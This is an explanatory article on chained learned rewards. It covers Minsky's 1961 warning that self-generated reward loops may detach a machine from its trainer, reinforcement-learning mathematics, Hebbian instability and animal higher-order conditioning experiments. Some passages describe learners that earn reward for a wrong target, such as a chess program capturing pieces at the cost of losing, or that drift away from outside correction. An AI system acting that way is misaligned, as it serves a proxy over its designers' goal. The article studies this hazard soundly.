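# Chained learned rewards and the problem of keeping them stable

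## Rewards, learned rewards and feedback loops

A learned reward is a signal that rewards a learner because reward has followed it before. People work for money, for example, because having it has regularly come before having other things. Psychologists call such signals secondary or conditioned reinforcers, and contrast them with primary rewards such as food, whose power to reward comes from evolution. Computer programs that learn by trial and error can use both. For a program, the primary reward is any reward that comes from outside it, such as a won game or a trainer's verdict.

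Learned rewards can also create further learned rewards, a process called reward chaining. If a bell that precedes food becomes rewarding, a light that precedes the bell may become rewarding too, and so on back along the sequence. Chaining gives a learner some encouragement at every stage of a long task, but it also creates a feedback loop in which rewards the learner generates itself can produce more rewards even when no food follows. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, pointed out this problem in 1961, and it has arisen again with language models that score their own answers.

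### A maze with food at the end

A hungry rat is at the entrance of a maze, with food at the far end. It has to choose a direction at every junction, and the rule it uses to choose is its policy. A policy may involve chance, such as going left nine times in ten at a particular junction. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning by trial and error, point out that the policy alone determines behaviour. The rat therefore shows what it has learned through changes in its policy.

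In the textbook's scheme, reward is a single number that the learner receives at each step. In the maze, the reward is 1 on the step that reaches the food and 0 on every other step. The learner's goal is to maximize the total reward over the long run, which may mean passing up an immediate reward.

Value is the learner's estimate of the total reward still to come from a given place. The last corridor of the maze contains no food, so the reward for standing in it is 0, but its value is high because food lies just beyond. Sutton and Barto call rewards primary and values secondary, since values are only predictions of reward. They add that a learner should nevertheless choose its actions by value, and that values are much harder to determine than rewards. The learner receives rewards directly from the environment, but it has to keep estimating values from experience for as long as it learns.

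Part of the difficulty is that the value of a place depends on what the learner will do next. One of the textbook's examples is a maze with two turns and four boxes at the end. Going left and then right leads to a reward of 4, going left twice leads to nothing, and the two boxes behind the right-hand turn hold 2 and 3. A rat that chooses well at the second junction should go left at the first, for 4 instead of 3. A rat that still makes its second choice at random will average 2 after going left and 2.5 after going right, so it does better by going right. Its estimate is correct for its current policy but misleading about the best one, which starts with a left turn.

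One more quantity completes the description. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 by which reward shrinks for each step of delay. If R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards on the coming steps, the total that the learner tries to maximise is

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, food one step away counts as 1, food two steps away as 0.9 and food eight steps away as about 0.48. The values of the places along the correct path therefore rise towards the food, and a rat that always moves to the neighbouring place with the highest value will walk straight to it.

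Discounting has a practical use, which Sutton and Barto bring out in an exercise. A designer gives a robot a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and finds that the robot shows no improvement. The trouble is that a run of ten steps and a run of ten thousand both earn exactly 1, so nothing in the reward favours the shorter one. With γ at 0.9, an escape on the tenth step counts as 0.39 and an escape on the twentieth as 0.14, and the robot has a reason to hurry. (A reward of −1 for every step before the escape would also work.)

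Discounting also keeps the total reward finite. If a learner receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, its undiscounted total is infinite, but its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

### Why late reward teaches slowly

Suppose the maze has eight junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and the experimenter lifts the rat out after any wrong turn. A rat that chooses at random reaches the food once in 256 runs on average. Every other run ends with a reward of 0, whether the rat went wrong at the first junction or the last, so a rat guided only by primary reward cannot tell which failed runs came closer to the food.

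A different problem arises if the rat can turn back from dead ends. It then always finds the food eventually, perhaps after forty choices, but the reward comes only after all of them, and some were mistakes. Working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a result is the problem of credit assignment. If the food strengthens all forty choices equally, it strengthens the mistakes too, and only the average over many runs will separate the useful turns from the useless ones.

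A learned reward eases both difficulties. If the experimenter starts a few runs in the last corridor of the strict maze, and the rat learns to associate the sight of that corridor with food, the sight itself becomes a reward. The rat needs seven correct turns to reach it, instead of the eight it needs to reach the food, so one random run in 128 is rewarded rather than one in 256. If the last corridor then makes the corridor before it rewarding, the rate rises to one in 64. Each further link doubles the rate, and when the chain reaches back to the first junction, half of all random runs bring some reward. In the forgiving maze, the learned reward makes feedback more precise, because it immediately follows the turn into the last corridor, whatever the rat did beforehand.

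The psychologist Clark Hull used the same idea in 1943 to explain how animals learn when reward comes late. He proposed that learned reward passes backwards from the goal. Sutton and Barto explain that this requires stimuli that occur regularly during the delay, and that where they exist it is as if the reward were not delayed at all. They also describe the counterpart in programs. One part of the program estimates values, another part chooses actions, and changes in the estimates serve the second part as an immediate reward while the primary reward is still far off. (Most such programs compute the change as a prediction error, a comparison between successive estimates.)

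All of this assumes that the last corridor's learned value is accurate. The rat in the example learned that value from food. It learned the values of the earlier corridors from other corridors, and a rat that never completes the maze has no way to check any of these values.

### Positive feedback

In positive feedback, an effect adds to its own cause. For example, a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker, an amplifier makes it louder, the loudspeaker plays it, and the microphone picks it up again. If each pass round the loop multiplies the signal by g, a signal that starts at 1 has size gⁿ after n passes.

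If g is 1.1, the signal grows to about 117 times its original size after fifty passes and keeps growing without limit, which is how a loudspeaker starts to howl. If g is exactly 1, the signal stays the same size. If g is 0.9, only about half a per cent of the signal remains after fifty passes, so a feedback loop can be harmless.

Persistence requires that nothing new enters the loop. If a fresh signal of 1 arrives on every pass, a loop with g at 0.9 settles at a total of 10, by the same sum as the discounted total above. With g at 1, the total grows by 1 on every pass, without limit.

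A loop can arise in the maze when two side passages, A and B, lead only into each other and neither has ever contained food. Suppose the rat has come to value A at 1 by accident. It then learns to value B because B leads to A, and it continues to value A because A leads to B. Each estimate sustains the other, though neither is based on finding food.

If the rat discounts by 0.9 each time it passes an estimate along, the error shrinks and the rat loses interest. If it does not discount at all, the error never fades, and the rat may circle through the two passages indefinitely. The error grows only if g is above 1. This can happen even when the rat discounts, if it counts B twice by treating the sight of B as a reward as large as B's value and also counting B's discounted value as reward still to come. The value of A then becomes 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 times the value of B, the value of B becomes 1.9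 times the new value of A, and after ten such passes an error of 1 has grown past 600. Errors can also grow without double counting. Discounting prevents this in a program that counts correctly and keeps a separate estimate for every place, but it can fail to do so when the same adjustable numbers serve many places at once.

A smaller γ shrinks errors faster, but it also shrinks the useful signal. A learner that can handle long chains of subproblems is therefore slow to forget its mistakes. With γ at 0.9, a place a hundred steps from the food has a value of about 0.00003, which is too small to guide the learner. With γ at 0.99, its value is 0.37, so a long chain can work, but the false value in the side passages lasts much longer. It takes 459 passes to fall below a hundredth of its original size, compared with 44 when γ is 0.9.

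Food keeps the ordinary rat's learned values stable. Each time the rat completes the maze, the food renews the value of the last corridor and, through it, the values of the places before, but nothing renews the values of A and B. Food is an outside signal, meaning information about reward that the learner's own estimates cannot change. An empty dish would be one too. But an outside signal helps only if the learner receives it, and a learner that can reward itself has less reason to seek it out. This raises the question of what keeps a learned reward tied to the primary reward it stands for once learned rewards can create others.

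### Runaway size and wrong target

The tie can break in two ways. The numbers can grow without limit (runaway size), as they did for the rat that counted B twice, or they can stay within bounds but reward the wrong thing (wrong target).

Sutton and Barto give a simple example of a wrong target. They advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning, and never for subgoals such as taking the opponent's pieces, because the program might find a way to take pieces even at the cost of losing the game. Such a program would earn reward for something other than winning, but its reward could not grow without limit. An opponent has fifteen pieces besides the king, so a program that earns 1 per capture can collect at most 15 in a game. The designer chose the faulty reward here, but a learner can acquire one just as faulty through its own experience.

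The rat can collect more reward by stepping in and out of the last corridor for ever than by eating. Suppose that the sight of the corridor brings a learned reward of 0.9 that never fades, and that a run ends when the rat eats. With γ at 0.9, a rat that enters the corridor and eats on the next step collects 0.9 for the sight and 0.9 for the discounted food, or 1.8 in all. A rat that keeps stepping in and out sees the corridor afresh on every second step and collects 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, which is more than twice as much. This total is finite, so watching for large numbers would not expose the fault.

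A target can also become wrong because the world changes. In the textbook's four-box maze, a rat that relies on stored values will keep heading for the box that used to hold a reward of 4 after the experimenter has changed that reward. Sutton and Barto note that the rat may have to run the maze many times before its values are accurate again. The rat gets the outside signal at the end of every run, but the signal's effect spreads back to the first junction slowly, and the learned reward there is out of date in the meantime.

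Fixing one failure may not fix the other. Capping every learned reward at 0.9 would prevent runaway size, but it would not have helped the rat at the corridor mouth, whose learned rewards were already within that cap. Inflated values also don't always spoil behaviour. In the four-box maze, the correct values of the first two turns are 4 and 3. If both were a thousand times larger, the rat would still correctly turn left. The rat that made its second choice at random had much smaller values, 2 and 2.5, but wrongly turned right.

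## Minsky states the problem, 1961

Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* appeared in January 1961 in the *Proceedings of the IRE*, an American engineering journal. It surveyed a field that had produced only a few substantial programs. Its part on learning builds up a machine in stages. At first the machine depends on a trainer for every reward. It then gains a unit that can produce its own rewards. The last stage adds a connection through which those rewards can create others, and this connection creates the feedback loop.

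### A machine and its Trainer

The simplest version of the machine responds to stimuli from its surroundings and remembers which decisions led to each response. Shortly afterwards, a Trainer sends it a positive or negative signal, which Minsky labels Z. A positive signal makes the machine more likely to repeat those decisions, and a negative one makes it less likely. The Trainer only selects from what the machine has already done and never shows it what to do, so the Trainer doesn't need to know how to solve a problem, as long as it can tell success from failure or a better attempt from a worse one. The Trainer could be a device that checks some feature of the surroundings.

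Minsky's example is an animal that must turn left or right, with probability p of turning right. If the Trainer wants right turns, each right turn earns a reward, which changes p to

θp + (1 − θ)

where θ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A negative signal changes p to θp. With θ at 0.9, a reward moves p a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1, so an animal that starts at 0.5 goes to 0.55, then to 0.595, and passes 0.95 after 22 rewards in a row. A smaller θ makes the animal learn faster. A θ close to 1 makes it learn slowly but protects it from being misled by a few accidental rewards. Minsky shows that the result is a kind of running average of past rewards, in which the most recent count most.

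The values in this part of the machine cannot grow without limit, because p stays between 0 and 1 whatever the Trainer does. But mistaken rewards change p in the same way as deserved ones. If something other than the Trainer started to send positive signals, 22 of them would turn an even choice into a habit.

Minsky doubted that gradual averaging of this sort should be central to artificial intelligence. He thought an intelligent learner should often be able to learn something definite from a single experience, such as a reason to reject a hypothesis, and he expected averaging devices to survive "mainly by default".

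### Unit U and channel Zu

The simple machine can learn only as well as its Trainer's feedback allows. If the Trainer recognises only complete solutions, a hard problem has what Minsky calls the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills of the American south-west. Small changes in the machine's behaviour usually don't affect its success, but occasionally they affect it greatly. A machine on the flat part, like the rat in the strict maze, gets no indication of which way to move.

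Minsky's answer was to let the machine generalise from what the Trainer does. He added a unit, U, through which all the Trainer's signals pass. U learns which stimuli have regularly accompanied reward and reproduces the reward signal when one of them appears again. It learns by association, as Pavlov's dogs did when they came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food. Minsky does not describe the conditioning process in detail. He reasons that a stimulus that has often accompanied reward probably indicates that something good has just happened.

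Suppose that the machine is learning to solve equations and the Trainer rewards it only for a correct final answer. Just before most rewards, the machine has reached an equation with a single x left in it. U learns this, and from then on the machine gets a reward for reaching such an equation, even if the Trainer is silent. (In Minsky's own example of an abstract signal, the machine learns to find verbal encouragement rewarding.)

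So far the learned rewards extend only one step back from the Trainer's reward, because U forms associations only with signals that the Trainer sends. Minsky removes this limit with a channel labelled Zu, drawn as a dotted line, which feeds U's own reward signals back into U, where they have the same effect as the Trainer's. An equation with a single x can now make the step before it rewarding, such as collecting all the x terms on one side, and that step can do the same for the one before it.

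Minsky hoped that this channel might let the machine handle chains of subproblems. He also hoped that, if the early problems taught U realistic associations, the machine would eventually be able to "detach itself from the Trainer."

He also wanted to apply U to predicted situations. Another device, P, would predict the result of an action, and U would evaluate that result, so that the machine could reject a bad move without making it. P would earn its own reward for correct predictions, and more if they were also novel. Minsky saw a simple case of this in Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which corrected its evaluation of a position by looking ahead. Once the Trainer had gone, events would still correct P, because a wrong prediction would earn it no reward, whatever value U put on the outcome. No comparable event would correct U when it overvalued a signal.

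### Two warnings

Minsky gives two warnings about the channel and the independence it makes possible. In the caption to his drawing of the machine, he writes that Zu forms a "positive symbolic feedback loop" and that something must be done to stabilise the system against it, though he never proposes a stabiliser. He calls the difficulty profound and suggests that it may explain why chained rewards are hard to demonstrate in lower animals. In the main text, he adds that the values of an independent machine may drift to a "nonadaptive" condition, in which they no longer serve the machine's purpose.

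The equation solver shows how the loop could start. It can expand x(x + 2) into x² + 2x and factor the result back into x(x + 2). The expanded form, A, and the factored form, B, have each sometimes appeared a little before a correct answer, so U has given each a slight power to reward. If the machine now expands and factors the same expression repeatedly, A and B regularly precede each other.

Without the channel, this habit should die out. Neither form brings a signal from the Trainer, so every repetition weakens their association with reward. With the channel, a reward signal follows each form every time, because the other form produces one. U cannot tell these signals from the Trainer's, so each repetition counts as further evidence that both forms lead to reward.

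Minsky gives no equation for U. As an illustration, suppose that in each round every signal gains a tenth of the other's strength:

new A = A + 0.1 × B

new B = B + 0.1 × A

Both signals start at 0.01, and the Trainer sends nothing. Because the two strengths are equal, each round multiplies both by 1.1. Each signal reaches about 1.17 after 50 rounds and about 138 after 100. If the Trainer's reward has a strength of 1, both signals exceed it in round 49.

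A single accidental association is enough to start the loop. If A begins at 0.02 and B at 0, the first round raises B to 0.002. The sum of the two then grows by a tenth in every round while the gap between them shrinks by a tenth, and after 50 rounds both again stand at about 1.17. The example leaves out forgetting, and real conditioning may have built-in limits, so it shows only that a loop of this kind can run away, not that every version of U would.

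Drift can produce a wrong target even if the rewards do not grow out of control. Suppose that all the early equations have whole-number answers. U learns to treat a whole number as a sign of success, which is realistic for those problems. Then the Trainer leaves, the equations get harder, and most of the correct answers are fractions. U still rewards whole numbers, and through the channel it also begins to reward whatever tends to produce them, such as rounding.

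Minsky's remarks on unlearning suggest why drift would be hard to reverse. A learner that has made a generalisation is likely to build on it, for example by storing its memories in terms of the properties it considers important. If it later finds that other properties would serve better, it has to translate or abandon the old records, and either may be a serious setback. He concludes that designers must choose a machine's early training with great care. Learned rewards have the same problem, because correcting one link in a chain leaves the machine with all the values it derived from that link.

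### The same loop in networks of neurons

Researchers had already met a similar problem in theories of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one nerve cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. Cells that often fire together would form groups, which he called cell assemblies, that could keep themselves active after the stimulus had gone. But a stronger connection makes joint firing more likely, which strengthens the connection further. *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales* describes this as an unstable positive feedback loop, like the one between a microphone and a loudspeaker.

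Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956), in *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, simulated networks of this kind on an IBM 704 computer. They reported that cell assemblies formed in an initially unorganised network but did not yet behave as the theory required. They do not say in their abstract whether they had to limit the strength of the connections. *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* (2026) gives a less favourable account, in which a network of 69 model neurons failed to form assemblies with sustained activity. The two accounts are compatible if groups of cells formed but could not sustain their firing. They may also refer to different networks, since Rochester and colleagues tested ideas from the psychologist Peter Milner as well as Hebb's.

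Milner (1957), in *The Cell Assembly*, explained why Hebb's original network could not hold a steady level of activity. He compared it to a nuclear reactor, which runs steadily when each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. In a reactor, a rise in activity slightly lowers that average, which brings the activity back down. In Hebb's network, a rise in activity makes every cell easier to fire, so the average goes up and activity rises further. The network therefore has only two stable states, "full on" and "full off". To fix this, Milner added cells that inhibit their neighbours. If one cell can fire ten others, activity spreads until inhibition blocks nine impulses in ten, and then levels off. He admitted that he could only assume the quantities involved had suitable values.

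Inhibition limits how many cells fire at once, but the connections can still grow, and later models limit them separately. One method is forgetting. *A dynamic attractor network model of memory formation, reinforcement and forgetting* adds a term to Hebb's rule that makes every connection decay in proportion to its strength. In the illustration above, a loss of 15 per cent per round would outweigh the gain of 10 per cent, and the false strengths of A and B would shrink to about 8 per cent of their starting size after 50 rounds. But useful associations decay too. A signal strengthened by real rewards would fall to about a tenth of its strength after 14 rounds without another reward.

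A second method, normalisation, holds the total strength of the connections into each cell (or group of cells) constant, so one connection can strengthen only if others weaken. *Unsupervised Learning of Persistent and Sequential Activity* tested this in a simulated network. Normalisation stopped the connections from all growing to their maximum, but they kept fluctuating strongly and never settled into a stable pattern. What the network had learned depended heavily on when the stimulation stopped.

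Normalisation would not fix the equation solver either. Suppose that a third signal, C, has earned a strength of 1 from the Trainer and gains nothing more, while A and B start at 0.01 each and grow as before. After every round, the machine rescales all three strengths to add up to 1. C begins with 98 per cent of the total. It has 30 per cent after 50 rounds and less than half of one per cent after 100, and the rest belongs to A and B, which lead only to each other.

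### Who gets the credit?

Minsky accepted the risks of self-reward because he saw no way to solve hard problems by judging only the final result. If a machine makes a million decisions while winning a chess game, a designer could give each one a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only where the decisions were nearly independent, as in some simple neural networks of the time, and that such machines were correspondingly weak at solving problems. He expected learning to take impossibly long where decisions depend on one another in a hierarchy. He suspected that many neural network researchers did not appreciate how urgent this credit-assignment problem was.

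Minsky took his preferred approach from Allen Newell, who had presented a design for a chess-playing machine at the 1955 Western Joint Computer Conference. Newell doubted that a program could learn anything in a reasonable time from wins, losses and draws. A result with three possible values carries at most about 1.6 bits of information, however long the game is. If the program instead pursues 40 separate goals during the game and can tell whether it achieved each one, it may get as many as 40 bits.

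Newell's program would judge its success one goal at a time. When it achieved a goal, it would reinforce the rules that had proposed the subgoals, and when it failed, it would inhibit them. Reinforcing rules rather than particular subgoals would let it use the lesson in other positions. Suppose the program's goal is to capture a knight, and a rule proposes first driving away the pawn that defends it. If the capture succeeds, the program strengthens that rule. If it then loses the game, the loss counts against the rule that proposed capturing the knight, but the rule for driving away defenders keeps its credit.

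Unit U rewards the machine as soon as a promising signal appears, whether or not success follows, but Newell's rule credits a subgoal only after the program has achieved the goal above it. Under Newell's rule, an equation solver that expanded and factored forever would get no credit, provided that its goals were to solve equations and that it could not alter the test for a solution. But the delay means that the program gets no reward for a subgoal until it has achieved the larger goal at least once, and that when it succeeds by luck, it credits subgoals that contributed nothing.

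### A program that learned more slowly than chance

Minsky's example of failed credit assignment was a program by Richard Friedberg that tried to learn to write other programs. Friedberg invented a very simple computer called Herman and simulated it on an IBM 704, together with a "teacher" and a "learner". The learner generated a random program of 64 instructions for a task such as computing the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The teacher checked the result. After a success, the learner became more likely to reuse those instructions in the same positions.

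The learner eventually solved some extremely simple problems, but according to Minsky it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg told The Harvard Crimson in January 1958 that the machine had succeeded, but added, "I am not satisfied by the way it came about."

The fault lay in rewarding instructions one at a time. An instruction that fetches the first bit is useful only if others fetch the second, combine the two and store the answer in the right place. If any of these is missing, the correct instruction fails along with the rest. Irrelevant instructions also share the success when a program works. Minsky argued that credit for a working program can go only to groups of instructions that do a job together. The search also had a mesa problem, since changing a single instruction rarely affected the result.

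In *A Learning Machine* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North modified the system and compared it with versions that had no scoring mechanism. They concluded that grading individual instructions could help a machine to learn. Minsky disagreed. Even with the changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the system still did slightly worse than chance. He thought the changes had helped only by making the search more random, which would bring its performance closer to chance.

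The two sides used different standards of comparison. Scoring may well have improved the machine relative to the same machine without it, but Minsky wanted to see it beat chance before he would accept that the learning mechanism worked. His standard matters more to anyone who wants to use such a machine, because a learner that does worse than guessing has no practical advantage. The same project clearly succeeded when the researchers divided a problem into parts and had the machine solve them in order, but that demonstration used no reinforcement.

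### Local success and graded training

Minsky concluded that designers of machines for complex problems would have to define success "in some rich local sense", so that a machine could learn from parts of a task as well as from the whole. He also concluded that they should give the machine a graded series of problems. The machine must be able to solve the first problem in reasonable time with the abilities it starts with, and each later problem by fairly simple combinations of methods it has already learned.

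If a task requires twenty correct yes-or-no choices and the machine learns only whether all twenty were right, random guessing takes about a million attempts on average. If a teacher divides the task into four problems of five choices each, and the machine keeps each solution before moving on, it needs an average of 32 attempts per problem, or 128 in all. This reduction depends on finding a suitable division. Minsky thought the only alternatives to graded training were to build advanced abilities into the machine from the start or to rely on exploration on the scale of biological evolution.

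Graded training also keeps the Trainer involved for longer. If the Trainer judges every problem in the series, an outside signal tests each new method before the machine builds on it, and a false learned reward has less time to spread. But the Trainer then has to set and judge many more problems, which postpones the independence that U was supposed to bring. Local success raises a similar difficulty, because somebody has to define success at each stage. If U defines it from its own associations, the feedback loop remains.

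In a footnote, Minsky suggested that a machine might select its own training series if its abilities developed slowly, as in maturation. The designer could limit how many levels of subgoals the machine could handle at first and allow deeper ones later. Minsky proposed this limit for goals, but it could also apply to channel Zu. If the machine at first let learned rewards reach back only one step from the Trainer's reward, there would be no loop through Zu, and the Trainer could correct those rewards before the machine began to chain them.

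## What animals show about chained rewards

Minsky suggested that the feedback loop might explain why chaining is so hard to demonstrate in lower animals. Experiments with dogs, rats and pigeons can test this idea. If learned rewards grew unchecked, animals would respond more and more strongly to signals that never lead to food. Responses would instead weaken with each step away from the food, until they were undetectable, if the rewards faded as they passed from one signal to the next.

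### Second-order conditioning

In the basic experiment, an animal first learns that a signal, such as a light, comes before food. Next, the experimenter repeatedly sounds a tone before the light but gives no food. Finally, the experimenter sounds the tone alone and measures the animal's response. The tone has never come before food, so if the animal salivates, the tone must have gained this power through the light. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning. A further signal that gained its power through the tone would show third-order conditioning.

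In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) described an experiment of this kind by his colleague Frolov. The dog had already learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome. Frolov held a black square in front of it for ten seconds, waited another fifteen, and then ran the metronome without giving food. The square had no effect at first, but on its tenth appearance the dog produced five and a half drops of saliva in the 25 seconds before the metronome started. Pavlov warned that the new signal had to end at least ten seconds before the old one began, and that a shorter gap gave a quite different result.

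Pavlov's laboratory could not get past the second order with food. It reached the third order only with electric shocks, in an experiment by Pavlov's colleague Foursikov. A touch on the dog's hind paw signalled a shock to its front paw, the sound of bubbling water signalled the touch, and a tone signalled the bubbling. The dog's defensive reaction started later and was weaker with each step away from the shock. Foursikov kept all three signals working for over a year with further training, but many attempts to add a fourth failed.

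These experiments show that a signal can pass some of its effect to another signal, and that the second signal's effect is weaker. But they cover only part of what Minsky had in mind. A dog that salivates at a black square is preparing for food, which doesn't prove that it would work to see the square, and a signal for a shock is not a reward.

The second step is fairly easy to demonstrate. *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022) reports higher-order conditioning in species including fruit flies, goldfish, pigeons, rats, monkeys and humans. Four pairings of the new signal with the old one can be enough when an animal is learning to fear something. Experiments with food have often needed more, such as 40 pairings for rats and 100 for pigeons. The effect may still be small. *Higher-Order Conditioning* (Honey and Dwyer, 2021)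 notes that Pavlov called second-order responses "in most cases very weak".

### How the procedure defeats itself

If an experimenter keeps presenting a signal without the food that used to follow it, the animal gradually stops responding to it, a process called extinction. The same happens with the light in the second phase of second-order conditioning, because every trial that teaches the animal to connect the tone with the light also teaches it that the light no longer brings food.

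A simple model shows how much this could matter. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, propose that the learned value of a situation, w, changes after each experience by

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

where u′ is the primary reward in the next situation, w′ is the learned value of that situation, and α is the speed of learning. The learned value therefore moves part of the way towards the total value of whatever comes next.

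Suppose that α is 0.1, that the light starts with a value of 1 and the tone with a value of 0, and that nothing follows the light. (This example omits the model's small penalty for waiting.) On each trial the tone's value moves a tenth of the way towards the light's, while the light loses a tenth of its own. After n trials the light's value is 0.9ⁿ and the tone's is 0.1 × n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. The tone's value peaks at about 0.39 after nine or ten trials and falls to 0.14 after thirty.

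If the experimenter stops at the peak and uses the tone to train a third signal in the same way, that signal reaches at most 0.15, and a fourth reaches 0.06. Slower learning doesn't help, because it slows the gain and the loss equally. These figures are only illustrative, but they follow the same pattern as Foursikov's results, in which each signal was weaker than the one it depended on. A chain could extend further if animals forgot more slowly than they learned.

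The experimenter could preserve the light's value by following it with food on separate trials. But the animal can then learn that the light brings food when it appears alone and no food when the tone comes first. Gostolupce and colleagues describe how the tone can become a signal that food is not coming, which works against the response it was supposed to produce. One study measured how much signals suppressed licking in rats. After 100 pairings, the new signal reduced this suppression, whether the experimenters presented the two signals together or one after the other. When they presented them together, 20 pairings were enough to produce this effect.

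However, the response to a new signal can survive after the response to the earlier signal has been extinguished. Honey and Dwyer list several experiments with this result, and Gostolupce and colleagues report a similar one when experimenters made the food itself less attractive. This suggests that the tone does more than remind the animal of the light. One explanation is that the animal links the tone directly to the emotional state that the light produced, so the response no longer depends on the light. The response does sometimes weaken, especially when the two signals are alike. For example, pigeons that had learned to peck at a blue light because it preceded a white one pecked less at the blue light once the white one had lost its effect.

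A learned signal can therefore keep its value after the reason for that value is gone. It may then become a wrong target, but its strength doesn't grow, so this is a different problem from runaway growth. Correcting the old signal won't necessarily correct a new one learned from it. Minsky similarly feared that a machine would keep the lessons it had built on an outdated generalisation.

### Chains that end in food

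A rat that runs a maze correctly gets food every time, so the corridors do not lose their value as the light does. Psychologists study this situation with chained schedules, in which an animal completes several tasks, or links, in a fixed order. Completing the last link produces food, while completing any earlier link produces only the signal for the next one.

In *Contingency and stimulus change in chained schedules of reinforcement*, Catania, Yohalem and Silverman tested pigeons on chains of three links. A peck completed a link only after a set time had passed. They compared these chains with a schedule of three separate parts, each with its own signal, in which pecking brought food in the last part and nothing in the others. The pigeons pecked faster in the middle link of the chain than in the middle part of the comparison schedule. This difference did not appear when the same signal accompanied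 all three parts. The researchers concluded that the signal for the next link rewarded pecking.

The middle link, however, tests only the signal that comes directly before food. Pecking in the first link is better evidence of chaining, because it produces a signal that leads only to another signal.

A signal's effect depends on its position in the chain. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes an experiment in which pigeons chose between two 20-second chains. One had a 15-second signal followed by a 5-second signal, and the other had the 5-second signal first. The pigeons preferred the chain that ended with the short signal by about two to one. They also pecked relatively more at the 5-second signal when it came just before food than when it started the chain.

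Animals can nevertheless learn to produce several responses in order. *Migratory Sleeplessness in the White-Crowned Sparrow (Zonotrichia leucophrys gambelii)* reports an experiment in which sparrows first learned to peck the correct one of three keys for seed. They then had to make two correct pecks in sequence, and later three, with food at the end of every successful sequence. The keys changed colour after each correct peck, and an error turned them off for five seconds. The correct sequence varied from session to session, so the birds could not rely on one fixed habit. Minsky recommended this kind of graded training for machines.

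The earlier links also depend on the later ones. *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* describes animals that licked a spout and then pressed a lever. Removing the lever temporarily reduced licking, as it would if the animals had learned licking as the first link of a chain. If the two activities had been competing for time, licking should have increased. Nobody had explicitly trained this chain, but the paper cites similar results from explicitly trained chains.

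### Tokens

Tokens are learned rewards that an animal can hold and save. At Yale in the 1930s, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that delivered one grape for each poker chip, as Natural History magazine reported in 1947. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) cite Wolfe's work and later studies as evidence that chimpanzees can relate a token to the value of food and respond similarly to both.

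A token that no longer buys food should lose its value through extinction, just as a metronome does when it no longer precedes a meal. But a chimpanzee can discover the change only by trying to spend the token. If it usually earns twenty tokens before visiting the machine, it may work for all twenty after the machine has stopped giving food. Food is still the outside signal that keeps the tokens' value accurate, but saving tokens delays that signal.

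Natural History also describes an animal called Trader that sometimes offered worthless yellow chips, usually after eating a lot of its favourite food. The writer joked that Trader enjoyed making a deal for its own sake. A full animal has little to lose by offering a worthless chip, but that doesn't explain why it would offer one at all. Trading may have become rewarding in itself, though one anecdote isn't enough to establish this.

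### Do signals reward, or only inform?

The evidence so far fits two views of what a signal does. Like food, it may reward whatever the animal did just before it appeared, or it may only indicate that food is nearer and so guide what the animal does next. The difference matters for Minsky's suggestion because his loop needs signals that reward, and animals have no such loop to stabilise if signals only inform.

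Catania and colleagues' result fits either view. Pigeons may peck faster in the middle link because the next signal rewards them, or because the present signal indicates that pecking will now bring food closer. The second explanation can also account for the single-signal test, since a pigeon that sees the same light throughout cannot tell which link it is in.

The choice between the two 20-second chains is harder to explain as guidance alone. Both chains led to food after the same delay, yet the pigeons preferred the one with the short final signal. According to delay reduction theory, as *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* describes it, a signal can become a learned reward if its appearance marks a reduction in the time left until reward. The short final signal appeared after 15 seconds and the long one after only 5, so the theory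 predicts that the short one will be more rewarding.

The theory also predicts that rewards early in a chain will be weak. In a chain of ten one-minute links, the total wait has shortened by only a tenth when the signal for the second link appears, but by nine-tenths when the signal for the last link appears. Two signals that led only to each other would never bring food nearer, so neither should become rewarding. But the same paper allows that a signal during a delay may work by indicating that reward is closer, so delay reduction does not by itself settle the dispute.

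Animals will also work for signals that show whether food is coming. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* gives two possible explanations. The signal for food may have become a learned reward because food follows it, or the information may be rewarding in itself. The first explanation has a difficulty, because by the same reasoning the signal for no food should discourage the animal from finding out.

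Some researchers apply the guidance view even to food. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment in which pigeons that had just found food in one place had to go to another place for more. They learned to move on after eating instead of repeating the response that had just brought food. They seem to have used the food as a cue for where to go next. However, the experiment doesn't rule out that rewards strengthen behavior, because the later food may have strengthened the habit of moving.

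A signal can both reward behaviour and guide it. In *Token Reinforcement*, Hackenberg (2009) reviews tokens in both roles and considers how they organise behaviour over time.

### Fading or runaway?

The experiments suggest that chained rewards fade. In Foursikov's dog, each added signal was weaker than the last, and further pairings without food can turn a second-order signal into one that suppresses the response. Minsky's premise was also too broad, since second-order conditioning is common and animals can learn sequences that end in food. In *Reinforcement and Reward*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky still wondered why only "the great-brained relatives of man" could learn to solve problems with many steps, and he stressed the problem of credit assignment.

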